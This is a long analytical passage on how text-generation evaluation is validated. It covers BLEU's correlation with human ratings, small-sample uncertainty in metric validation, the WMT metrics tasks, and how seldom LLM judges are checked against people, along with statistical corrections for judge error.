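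| the nurse gave the patient some water | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 0.75 | 48 |
| the nurse gave the patient a glass of wine | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 1 | 86 |
| the patient received some water from the nurse | 5/8 | 2/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0.88 | 0 |

The only translation with a serious error gets by far the highest score. The third is accurate but scores zero, because BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any of its terms is zero. Researchers normally avoid such zeros by adding up the n-gram counts over a whole test set before calculating the shares. They hope that over hundreds of sentences, the better system will share more phrases with the references, even though many individual scores are misleading.

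### The original validation

Papineni and colleagues tested this on English translations of Chinese news from three commercial programs and two human translators. Ten native English speakers rated the translations for readability without seeing the Chinese, and ten native Chinese speakers rated them against the original. Each group rated 250 translations, 50 from each program or translator. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

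Each of those correlations comes from only five points, which fall into two groups. The human translators had BLEU scores of 0.19 and 0.26, while the programs scored between 0.05 and 0.09. Almost any measure that could distinguish people from the translation programs of 2002 would have correlated highly with the ratings. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that BLEU can rank three programs or two versions of one program, which is how developers mostly use it.

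### Reiter's review of 284 correlations

Researchers now evaluate metrics at two levels. At the system level, they check whether the metric ranks whole systems as people do, and at the segment level, whether it separates good translations of individual sentences or paragraphs from bad ones. A metric may do well at the system level and badly at the segment level, as the nurse example suggests BLEU will.

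In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) searched the titles in the main archive of NLP papers and found 34 papers that reported 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations, either of systems or of individual texts. He excluded studies of fewer than five systems (or five texts), because a rank correlation from fewer than five points can't be significant.

Reiter borrowed a standard from medicine to decide which correlations were high enough. Trials of an AIDS drug may measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting to see how long patients live. A German institute that assesses treatments accepts such substitutes only if reliable studies show a correlation of about 0.7 or more with the real outcome. Reiter called correlations from 0.70 to 0.85 medium and correlations above 0.85 high.

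Most system-level correlations for machine translation were medium or high. Correlations for individual translations were poor, as were correlations for other text-generation systems at both the system and text level. Five of the six correlations for other kinds of NLP system were low. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU as a diagnostic tool for developing translation systems, but not for evaluating single texts or for tasks other than translation. He thought that even a translation paper should not rest its main claim on BLEU.

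The human evaluations used in these correlations were also weak by medical standards. Only one paper compared the BLEU scores of whole systems with how well people performed a task, and all its correlations were low or negative. No paper measured the effect on people using a system in real life, so BLEU's good results only show agreement with human raters.

Reiter noted that the correlations varied widely even for similar tasks. In ten years of WMT results for news, BLEU's correlation with human rankings ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 for German to English and from −0.43 to 0.83 for English to German. He took this as a sign that validity depends on the details of the systems, texts and rating procedure. Some of the variation may be chance. If the true correlation were 0.5 every year and each year's task had ten systems, results between about −0.2 and 0.86 would not be unusual. The organisers also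 changed the type of correlation they used in 2014. Whatever the cause, a researcher still has to guess how well BLEU will work on the next set of systems.

### Ten systems are a small sample

A system-level correlation has only as many points as there are systems. The usual way to calculate its uncertainty, Fisher's, converts the correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n systems. For r = 0.80, z is 1.10. With ten systems the standard error is 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.36 to 1.84. Converted back, that is a correlation between 0.34 and 0.95.

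| Number of systems | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

A correlation of 0.80 over ten systems could thus be low, medium or high by Reiter's standard. The 0.96 in the original validation has a confidence interval from 0.51 to almost 1. The calculation treats the systems as a random sample of those the metric might have to score, which is a generous assumption because researchers usually take whichever systems they can get.

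Small sets of systems are still common. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares nine systems and finds that the Kendall's tau between overlap metrics and human judgments rises from 0.67 in one condition to 0.89 in another. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so the metrics agreed with people on the order of 30 pairs in the first condition and 34 in the second. The paper warns that its correlations are sensitive to noise.

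*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) reports a perfect rank correlation between BLEU and human scores for three systems translating Fongbe, a West African language. The paper's published scores give a correlation of only 0.5, because people rated GPT-4o just above Claude (1.05 against 1.03), while Claude's BLEU score was well above GPT-4o's. Even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence with three systems, since a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of matching the human ranking exactly.

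### One bad system can make a metric look good

Outliers, systems much better or worse than the rest, are another problem. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* that outliers often lead to falsely confident conclusions about a metric.

Suppose a metric's scores for nine competitive systems are uncorrelated with the human scores, and a tenth system is d standard deviations below the average of the nine on both. The correlation across all ten is then d²/(10 + d²), which is 0.78 when d is 6. That correlation comes entirely from the tenth system's low scores, and the metric can't rank the nine systems that researchers care about.

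Pooling outputs from strong and weak systems has a similar effect. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) compared four newer metrics with a score for whether the conversation succeeded. Across about 56,000 outputs from ten systems, the correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.53. Within each of the two strongest systems they were close to zero, so the pooled correlations mostly reflected differences between systems. Each system had about 5,600 outputs, so a small sample can't explain the near-zero correlations.

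Mathur and colleagues proposed comparing pairs of systems instead. For a given improvement in a metric, they counted two kinds of error: accepting an improvement that people did not find significant, and rejecting one that they did. WMT's organisers have published related thresholds in recent years. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that a difference of 0.87 BLEU points has an 80% chance of being statistically significant on BLEU itself, but that the difference must be about 3 points to have an 80% chance of being significant in human scores. A test set large enough to detect one BLEU point, the case that Card and colleagues examined, can therefore reliably detect a difference that people may not notice. The organisers pooled 14 language pairs to calculate these thresholds and warn against using them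 in place of a significance test or a human evaluation.

### Summarisation has the same problem

Summarisation researchers have long relied on ROUGE, which also counts overlapping words and phrases. They often report that newer metrics correlate better with human judgments, but when only a few systems are evaluated, the difference may be due to chance. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) worked out how to test this in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. One of their methods, bootstrapping, repeatedly draws a new data set at random from the existing one and recalculates the correlation. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the correlation is.

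On three sets of human annotations, the intervals were wide. Many metrics showed no significant improvement over ROUGE, although two recent ones, QAEval and BERTScore, did in some settings. A follow-up, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), reported a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.84 on a widely used data set for the version of ROUGE that counts two-word sequences, so on that evidence the metric could be useless or very good.

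Part of this uncertainty is easy to remove. People can judge only a small share of the documents in a test set, but a program can score them all. The follow-up did this and obtained narrower intervals. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found that a larger sample also narrows them. Scoring more documents gives a better estimate of each system's quality, but the number of systems stays the same, so a few outliers can still determine the correlation.

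### How the WMT task changed

WMT's organisers have responded to many of these criticisms by changing both the human scoring and the statistics, and the task is now run far more carefully than the studies that cite it.

Until 2016, annotators in the human evaluations behind Reiter's WMT figures ranked several translations of each sentence. Annotators later scored each translation directly. Under a more detailed procedure called MQM, they mark every error, and a formula generally subtracts one point for each minor error and five for each major one. In 2025 most language pairs were evaluated with a simpler version, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark errors as minor or major and then choose an overall score from 0 to 100, where 33 means "flawed" and 66 means "good".

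WMT26 (2026) replaced this with contrastive ESA, in which an annotator sees three systems' translations together. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) gives some evidence for the change, citing a study in which annotators agreed better when they marked two translations side by side. But the new procedure also created a new standard. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026), an entry in that year's task, points out that developers could not know how this standard would differ from the old one.

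The statistics changed because ordinary correlations give outliers too much weight. From 2021 to 2023 the organisers used pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as people do. This limits the effect of one terrible system but does not remove it, since among ten systems the terrible one still accounts for nine easy pairs out of 45. Pairwise accuracy also treats a near-tie like a clear win. If people rate system A slightly higher and the metric scores B slightly higher, the pair counts as an error, even if neither difference is significant.

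The task has since used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares p-values. Suppose a one-sided test of whether system A is better than system B gives p = 0.45 on the human scores and p = 0.55 on the metric's scores. The metric then scores 1 − 0.10, or 0.90, for that pair. In 2025 this let the organisers separate the metrics into 20 groups instead of ten. They form the groups with significance tests, including a permutation test that Deutsch and colleagues proposed. Two metrics in different groups may still not differ significantly, because the organisers start a new group at the first metric that differs significantly from any one ranked above it.

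### What the latest editions found

The 2025 task tested 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its own translation models, reproduces part of the official findings for 2026. The table gives some results from both years.

| Metric | 2025, systems | 2025, segments | 2026, systems | 2026, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) or Gemini 3.6 Flash (2026) as a judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
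| chrF (overlap of characters) | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word fragments) | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | not given | not given |
| COMET22 (trained on human scores) | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |

The figures are comparable only within a column, because the language pairs and the segment-level statistic changed. An uninformative metric can also score well above zero. In 2025, a metric that was deliberately given only the source text, and so could not distinguish one system's translations from another's, scored 0.51 at the system level.

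Language models led at the system level in both years. In 2025 they were poor at the segment level, where simple overlap metrics did better, but by 2026 they led there too. (Tencent adds a row for its own metric, which beats the best official entry by an average of 0.832 to 0.830. It gives no interval for that difference.)

BLEU beat COMET22 in 2025, a surprise after years in which trained metrics had done much better than word overlap. Lavie and colleagues mention the harder and longer texts and the wider range of languages. Another cause is that some developers now tune their translation systems to score well on metrics of the COMET family. When the organisers left out systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET22's score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU's, which hardly changed. A metric can pass its validation, become popular for that reason, and then lose validity because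 developers optimise for it.

The same results also show a weakness in BLEU, which depends on the quality of the reference. Its system-level score was 0.15 lower for language pairs with poor references than for those with good ones. WMT's 2026 references were either corrected machine translations or synthetically generated, which might favour systems similar to those used to produce them.

BLEU also missed some catastrophic translations. In 2025 several systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, for example writing Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. On a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, a second human annotator scored 86% at detecting catastrophic translations into Serbian, Claude 4 scored 73%, and BLEU scored 18%.

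All of this assumes the human scores are right. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had highly skilled professional translators annotate errors by another procedure and compared the results with WMT's annotations. The translators found 90% of the errors WMT's annotators had marked, but those annotators had marked only 21% of the errors the translators found. Some of the extra errors may be matters of taste, like the false alarms in usability inspections. In Tencent's own test, ten professional annotators scored the same translations from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of their scores for a single translation averaged nearly 16 points.

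WMT's evaluations are large enough to average out much of this noise when comparing systems. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 102,060 annotated items and 48 systems in the 2026 release. Individual segments have fewer annotations to average, and only about a fifth of the segment translations in that count had more than one. Some languages get no human evaluation; for example, the organisers dropped English to Korean from the 2026 metrics task because they could not obtain one.

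### Why the results have so little influence

BLEU is one of the most frequently tested evaluation methods in NLP, yet many researchers use metrics without regard to the results of such tests. Four years after Reiter advised against using BLEU outside translation, more than half of the practitioners in Zhou and colleagues' survey still regularly borrowed metrics from other tasks.

Researchers probably keep using BLEU partly because earlier papers used it, as happened with other methods. If those papers reported BLEU scores but did not publish their translations, nobody can rescore the systems with a better metric, so a researcher who drops BLEU can't compare new results with theirs. Researchers can also justify using BLEU by citing a validation with a correlation of 0.99.

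Validation results are also hard to apply beyond the languages and texts they come from, because BLEU's agreement with human judgments varies widely. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), that agreement was close to random from Spanish into Esperanto and moderate in the other direction. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026), which used the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, found almost no correlation between BLEU and human rankings of systems. But *LocQE* (2026), which studied software and product texts adapted for other countries, found that overlap metrics agreed with people much better than in earlier work. Someone working with a new language or type of text can't tell from the WMT results how well BLEU will agree with people, and would have to collect human scores to find out.

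BLEU is a reasonable development tool. The 2016 thesis *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* lists three advantages of automatic metrics: developers can quickly see which changes help, research groups can compare systems cheaply if they use the same data, and the scores are free of human bias and error. The third is doubtful, since BLEU depends on one person's choice of words in the reference, but the first two hold. A developer who changes one component and sees BLEU fall by ten points learns within minutes that something is probably broken. Papineni and colleagues described a similar purpose for BLEU, to "weed out bad ideas from good ideas".

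BLEU also has the advantage that developers now tune their systems to COMET instead, though this may be temporary. They once tuned their systems to BLEU and could do so again if it came back into fashion. Research groups can easily compare their BLEU scores only if they use identical settings, because the score depends on how the program splits text into words. Lavie and colleagues give the software version and settings for their BLEU scores, including separate word splitters for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

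WMT itself uses metrics in a similar way. In 2025 the organisers ranked the translation systems automatically to help choose which ones people would evaluate. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that use metrics to select their output, and said that the human ranking would replace it. The automatic filter did not flag the systems that wrote in the wrong language or script, so human annotators evaluated their translations and scored many of them below 10 out of 100.

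## Language models as judges, and how seldom they are checked

Translation researchers can look up how well the latest language models scored translations in the yearly WMT task. People who use a language model to score chat replies, summaries or answers to questions usually have no such test, so they have to check the judge themselves or trust it unchecked.

### How a judge works

The prompt for an LLM judge usually contains the user's question, the output to be judged, the criteria and the verdict format, and sometimes a correct answer for reference. Some judges score one output at a time, while others compare two and pick the better one. Researchers may also ask the model to reason in writing before it decides, or combine the verdicts of several models.

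Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, used a typical design to score answers against a reference answer. The judge receives two prompts, which present the two texts in opposite orders, and responds to each with 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact one. A program divides both scores by 4 and averages them. Swapping the order guards against position bias, a tendency to favour a text because of its position. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a literature survey, reports that judges also tend to prefer longer answers regardless of quality, and to prefer their own output.

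According to the survey, LLM judges have spread because they are fast and cheap, older metrics have well-known limits, and people believe that the judges agree closely with human raters. An influential 2023 study found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, but the study tested only English. The survey examined 33 papers that used judges in multilingual work or for languages with little training data. More than half compared the judge with human or other trusted labels, though the survey counted a paper even if it did so for only one language. Only one of the 33 combined the verdicts of different judges.

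### From under 1% of papers to 46%

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, measured the change across text-generation research. They collected 14,171 papers from four NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. Because that was too many to read, they had three language models answer whether each paper generated text and whether it used automatic metrics, an LLM judge or human evaluation. They took the majority answer, and a fourth model then checked it against the paper. They left out tasks such as writing code, where running the program shows whether the output is right, and kept the 30 most common remaining tasks, which left 3,334 papers.

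Fewer than 1% of these papers used an LLM judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the six years. The share using automatic metrics such as BLEU stayed at about 95%, so most papers with an LLM judge used it alongside these metrics.

It is less clear that LLM judges replaced human raters. In a regression that allowed for year, task and conference, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to report a human evaluation as papers without one (95% interval 1.16 to 1.41). Yang and colleagues conclude that more use of judges does not mean less human evaluation, but the regression can't rule out substitution. A team that scores short answers by exact match may need neither a judge nor human raters, and such teams lower the rate of human evaluation among papers without judges. To detect substitution, one would have to know whether teams that used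 judges would otherwise have used human raters.

### Two validation figures and their denominators

The review's best-known figures are that fewer than 8% of papers validated an LLM judge against people, and that 16% did so in 2025. The denominators of both percentages include papers that had no LLM judge.

| Papers | Number | Share that compared the judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| All papers, 2020–2025 | 3,334 | 7.6% |
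| All papers from 2025 | not given | 16% |
| Papers with an LLM judge | 679 | 37.4% |
| Papers with an LLM judge and a human evaluation | 433 | 58.7% |

The third row shows how often researchers check their judges. In 254 of the 679 papers (37%), they compared the judge with people. Another 246 papers had no human evaluation at all. The remaining 179 used both a judge and human evaluation but reported no comparison. In about three-quarters of those 179, the judge and the people had assessed at least one of the same criteria, so the researchers could have validated the judge with data they already had. The 2025 figure is similar, since 16% of all papers is about 35% of those with a judge.

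A checking rate of 37% is low for a method on which so many results depend, but it is much better than 8%. It is also far above the rate for the 39 systems in the SPHERE review, whose teams hardly tested their questionnaires. Some of the papers that reported no check may have relied on someone else's published validation, which is reasonable if the task, criterion and model are the same.

All these counts come from language models, so they need checking too. People read the text of 90 of the 433 papers and decided whether each compared its judge with human ratings. They agreed with the model on 80 papers, or 89%. The published totals imply that six of the model's 72 positive answers and four of its 18 negative ones were wrong. If those error rates held for all 433 papers, the true number of validations would be about 270, or 40% of the papers with a judge, instead of 254. Eighteen negatives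 are too few for a precise correction, but no plausible correction would change the main finding. People also found the question hard, and two readers of the same paper agreed only 76% of the time.

The model did much worse at collecting the results of these comparisons. It found 4.3 per paper on average, while people found 13.9, mostly because converting PDF files to plain text destroyed the tables. GPT-4o had similarly missed effect sizes in the tables of CHI papers. The loss skewed the model's results toward overall quality, because authors tend to mention agreement on overall quality in the text and report the separate criteria in a table. Overall quality accounted for 26% of the results the model found, compared with 6% of those that people found.

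For results by criterion, Yang and colleagues therefore used only the 70 papers in which human readers had found a comparison. Judges' median correlation with people was moderately high on overall quality, but around 0.4 or lower on fluency and coherence, where it varied widely between studies. Judges also agreed poorly with people on usefulness for a task. Validating a judge on overall quality therefore does not validate its fluency scores.

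The correlations could be low even if the judges are good at recognising fluent text. Nearly everything current systems write is fluent, and when outputs hardly differ, small disagreements are enough to bring a correlation close to zero. Human raters would also correlate poorly with one another on such texts. To tell whether the judges or the similarity of the texts explains the low correlations, researchers need to know how well people agree on the same items, which a correlation between the judge and an average human score does not show.

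### A typical check: 128 out of 150

*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how researchers usually validate a judge. In the study, AI agents looked for obstacles to reproducing 1,149 machine learning papers, and GPT-5.5 judged whether the problems they found matched problems that users had reported on GitHub. To test the judge, one person labelled 150 pairs of problems. The person and the judge agreed on whether a pair matched at all in 128 cases (85%).

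With 150 pairs, the 95% interval for that figure is about 79% to 90%. The judge called two-thirds of the pairs a match and the person called 60% a match, so they would be expected to agree on 53% of pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.69.

Whether 85% agreement is good depends on how often two people would agree, which can't be measured with one labeller. The judge would be about as good as a human annotator if a second person had agreed with the first on 85% of the pairs, but clearly worse if the two had agreed on 97%. The labeller also saw the judge's explanation for each pair, with only the verdict hidden, and a fluent explanation may have persuaded the labeller to agree.

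The share of true matches that the judge appears to find also depends on how the team chose the pairs. The team took 50 that the judge had called exact matches, 50 that it had called looser matches and 50 that it had rejected. The person accepted 84 of the 100 matches and also saw a match in six of the 50 rejected pairs, so the judge found 84 of the 90 true matches in the sample, or 93%. If the judge called only one pair in ten a match in the full data, the same error rates would mean that it found just 44% of the true matches, because 12% of a much larger group of rejected pairs would be missed matches. Li and colleagues say that their figure applies within the validation sample.

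All 150 pairs involved problems found by one agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, the same model that served as the judge. The study then compares four models and ranks GPT-5.5 first. That ranking may well be correct, but the check doesn't show that the judge is equally strict with the other three.

### Is the judge as good as another person?

Researchers report a judge's agreement with people in several ways, and a poor judge can score well on some of them. If 90% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time but has a kappa of zero. Correlation ignores a constant difference between the judge's scores and people's scores. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores could have a correlation of 0.95 with people's scores but a kappa of only 0.45.

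Their method therefore has two steps. They collected 1,994 answers to questions from six data sets and had three trained experts score each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. In the first step, they tested 54 language models as judges, and 36 passed by giving scores that had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average. A model with 4 billion parameters did as well as GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.818.

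The three experts form three pairs, with an average kappa of 0.801. In the second step, Han and colleagues subtract this average from the judge's average kappa with the experts, then divide by the standard deviation of the three pairs' kappas. They call a judge "human-like" if the result, z, is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. Of the 54 models, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

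Using human agreement as the yardstick is sound, but these categories are unreliable because they depend on a standard deviation estimated from three numbers, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The published z-scores also don't fit the stated average of 0.801. One model with a kappa of 0.780 has a z of −0.04, so the scores seem to be centred on about 0.78. If they were centred on 0.801 with the same spread, none of the four super-consistent models would qualify for that label, and several human-like ones would fall below the human-like range. The kappas are more informative. The best judges reached 0.81, so on this task they agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But this was a favourable task, in which trained raters compared an answer with a correct answer, and a judge that does well at it may do badly at rating empathy or style.

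Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison into a statistical test. It requires at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that several of them have labelled:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, see whether the judge or the missing annotator agrees better with the remaining people. Ties count for both.
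3. Test whether the judge does at least nearly as well as the missing annotator over all items, with an allowance called ε.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the first annotator agrees with the other annotators more closely than the judge does on 20 of 100 items, less closely on 15, and equally on 65. The annotator is at least as good on 85 items and the judge on 80, so the judge is 5 percentage points behind. The judge wins with an ε of 0.2 (p = 0.007) but not with an ε of 0.1 (p = 0.20).

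The result therefore depends heavily on ε, which represents the time and money that a judge saves. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A higher value for experts makes economic sense because they cost more, but it also gives the judge the most leeway on tasks that need experts, such as assessing emotional support for young people, where a worse label may do the most harm. A report that a judge "passed" is hard to interpret without the value of ε.

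They applied the test to six language models and ten data sets. On nine of the data sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but results varied between aspects of the same task. For skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour and struggled with shape. For replies to queer teenagers who had asked for emotional support, every model passed on sensitivity and every model failed on four of the other nine aspects. When the models rated summaries, most passed on coherence and relevance, but not on consistency or fluency.

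The fluency result agrees with the review by Yang and colleagues, but the coherence result seems to conflict with it. Both coherence findings could be right, because if people disagree with each other about coherence, a judge may correlate weakly with their ratings and still match the group as well as a single person does.

A judge that fails the test is not necessarily worse than people. On MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, GPT-4o chose the majority answer 68% of the time and pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time, yet GPT-4o did not win against any of the three experts. Each expert had labelled only about 82 comparisons, so the test may have lacked statistical power. The test is also hard to pass when annotators disagree a lot, which Calderon and colleagues regard as a useful warning that the guidelines or the annotators may be the problem.

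Many existing data sets don't meet the requirements because different people labelled different items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the approach to such data sets by testing whether agreement across all the annotations stays about as high when the judge replaces a human annotator.

### Correcting the score

Researchers can still get a usable estimate from a judge with known faults by correcting for those faults. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The formula uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects).

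Take a system that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The judge accepts 540 of the 600 correct answers and also 80 of the 400 wrong ones. It therefore reports 620 correct answers, or 62%. In general:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

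true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 0.42 / 0.7, which is 60%.

The error is small in this example because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. With this judge, they cancel exactly when the true rate is 67%. The judge scores systems below that rate too high and systems above it too low. A system with a true rate of 40% would score 48%, and one with 80% would score 76%, so a real gap of 40 points would shrink to 28.

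Researchers estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a validation set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled, and the uncertainty of those estimates carries over to the corrected score. The correction also divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a J of 0.7 widens the margin of error by a factor of 1.4, and dividing by 0.2 widens it by a factor of 5.

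The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the example, assuming the judge scores 2,000 answers and people label a separate random sample.

| Answers with human labels | Human labels alone | Judge's score, corrected | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.6 points | ±13.9 | ±9.7 |
| 100 | ±9.6 | ±10.1 | ±7.0 |
| 200 | ±6.8 | ±7.4 | ±5.0 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 | ±4.3 | ±2.5 |

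If the team ignored the judge's mistakes, it would report 62% with a margin of about 2 points. Accounting for those mistakes with 200 labels widens the margin to 7.4 points. This is slightly wider than the margin from the 200 human labels without any judge, so scoring the extra 2,000 answers has gained nothing. That is because the formula uses the labels only to estimate how often the judge errs, and not as direct evidence about the system. With a better judge, whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the corrected margin with 200 labels would be 4.1 points, against 6.8 for the labels alone.

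### Prediction-powered inference and "Noisy but Valid"

Prediction-powered inference, the method in the last column, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes a recent version, PPI++, as:

estimate = human average on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled answers)

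Suppose people accept 57% of the 200 labelled answers. The judge accepts 59% of the same answers and 62% of the large set. The labelled answers were apparently a little worse than those in the large set, so the method raises the human figure. With a λ of 0.65, the estimate is 57 + 0.65 × (62 − 59), or about 59%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be close to the human average, which limits the harm a bad judge can do.

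This efficiency depends on labelling a fair sample of the answers under study. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it still works when the validation set has a different mix of right and wrong answers, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A team could then measure its judge once and reuse those figures for each new system.

Fiedler shows how badly this shortcut can fail. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and system B 57%, but B's wrong answers sound more convincing, so the judge rejects only 70% of them, compared with 80% of A's. The judge then scores A at 62% and B at 64.2%. If the team corrects both scores using the judge's error rates on A, A comes out at 60% and B at 63%. The correction widens the worse system's lead from 2.2 points to about 3.

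Fiedler found a similar problem in real data, using two language models to judge answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key. One judge had a J of 0.38 on one system's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Applying the same correction to both systems produced a confidently negative difference between them, when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, with intervals, before trusting a comparison. This requires labelling some answers from every system, which cancels much of the saving from using a language model as judge. The check on *ReproRepo* covered a single agent, so it lacks these per-system figures.

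Some teams only need to know whether a system's failure rate is below a set limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that converts the limit into a corresponding rate of failures flagged by the judge, then lowers that threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge.

If the limit on the failure rate is 25% and the judge, as before, flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, a system exactly at the limit would have 27.5% of its answers flagged. With 10,000 judged answers and perfect knowledge of the judge, the team could approve any system with fewer than 26.8% flagged. If the team has only 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, the threshold drops to about 22.1%. These thresholds correspond to true failure rates of about 24% and 17%. Feng and colleagues call this kind of loss the "oracle gap".

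Feng and colleagues prove that their test beats one based on human labels alone only if the judge is good enough. The judge in this example is borderline, because a test using only 100 human labels would also approve a system with about 17 failures. In their experiments, prediction-powered methods had more power than their test. They accept the lower power because their test gives the judge's error rates, which helps a team decide whether to look for another judge.

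### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections treat human judgments as correct. Lee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and also assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. These are strong assumptions, given that ReproHum found errors in every human evaluation it examined closely.

Careless human labels can make a judge look worse than it is. If two people each label 90% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will agree with each other 82% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with each of them 90% of the time, and a correction based on either person's labels would change scores that were already right. A judge that agrees with one person 85% of the time could therefore be more accurate than the other person.

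Mistakes that a judge shares with people are more dangerous because they make the judge look better. If people and the judge are both impressed by long, confident answers, they will both favor many wrong ones. A higher kappa or a larger validation set wouldn't reveal this, and neither would the alternative annotator test, which only measures whether a judge could take a person's place in the group.

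Researchers can avoid this problem in mathematics, programming and factual questions by testing a judge against answers known to be correct, as Fiedler did. Judges did much worse on JudgeBench, which uses this method, than in comparisons with human preferences. According to Han and colleagues, many strong judges did only slightly better than chance on its hard pairs. Those judges were 2024 models, and judges have improved since. Helpfulness and tact have no answer key, so the best available evidence for them is probably ratings from several independent raters per item, with the raters' agreement reported next to the judge's.

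### Cards and checklists

Several groups proposed reporting standards in 2026. The most extensive is *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of five cards with 45 numbered questions. The questions cover who the evaluation is for, what its criteria leave out, which prompts and models the team tried, which version of the judge it used and when, and what harm a wrong result could cause. Chehbouni and colleagues object to the habit of reporting one correlation with a reference metric as proof of validity, because such a correlation reflects only one aspect of it.

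A validation of a language model judge applies to one model with one prompt, and companies replace their models every few months. If a team doesn't record which version it used, nobody can tell whether an earlier check still applies.

The checklist by Yang and colleagues is much shorter. It asks authors to name the property that each metric is meant to measure, and to validate a judge separately for every criterion, either by citing a public benchmark that covers the criterion or by labelling some outputs themselves. Where the judge agrees poorly with people, experts should remain the main source of evidence. Following only the second item would address the most common failure in the review, since most of the 179 papers that used both kinds of evaluation without comparing them already had ratings on a shared criterion.

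As with the SPHERE card, researchers could fill in the LLJ cards as a formality. Only a few of the 45 questions are about whether the team has tested the judge for validity or reliability, and a team can complete the cards by answering "no" to those. Neither list sets a minimum number of labels or raters. A check like the one for *ReproRepo*, with 150 pairs and one labeller, would count as validation on both.

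## Sixteen software developers, and whom a small sample represents

The check on *ReproRepo* had 150 labels but only one labeller. User studies can also collect many observations from few people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a widely discussed example, a trial of AI coding tools by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The trial's 246 observations were enough to find a statistically significant effect, but they came from 16 developers, so that result doesn't establish whether the effect would hold for other developers.

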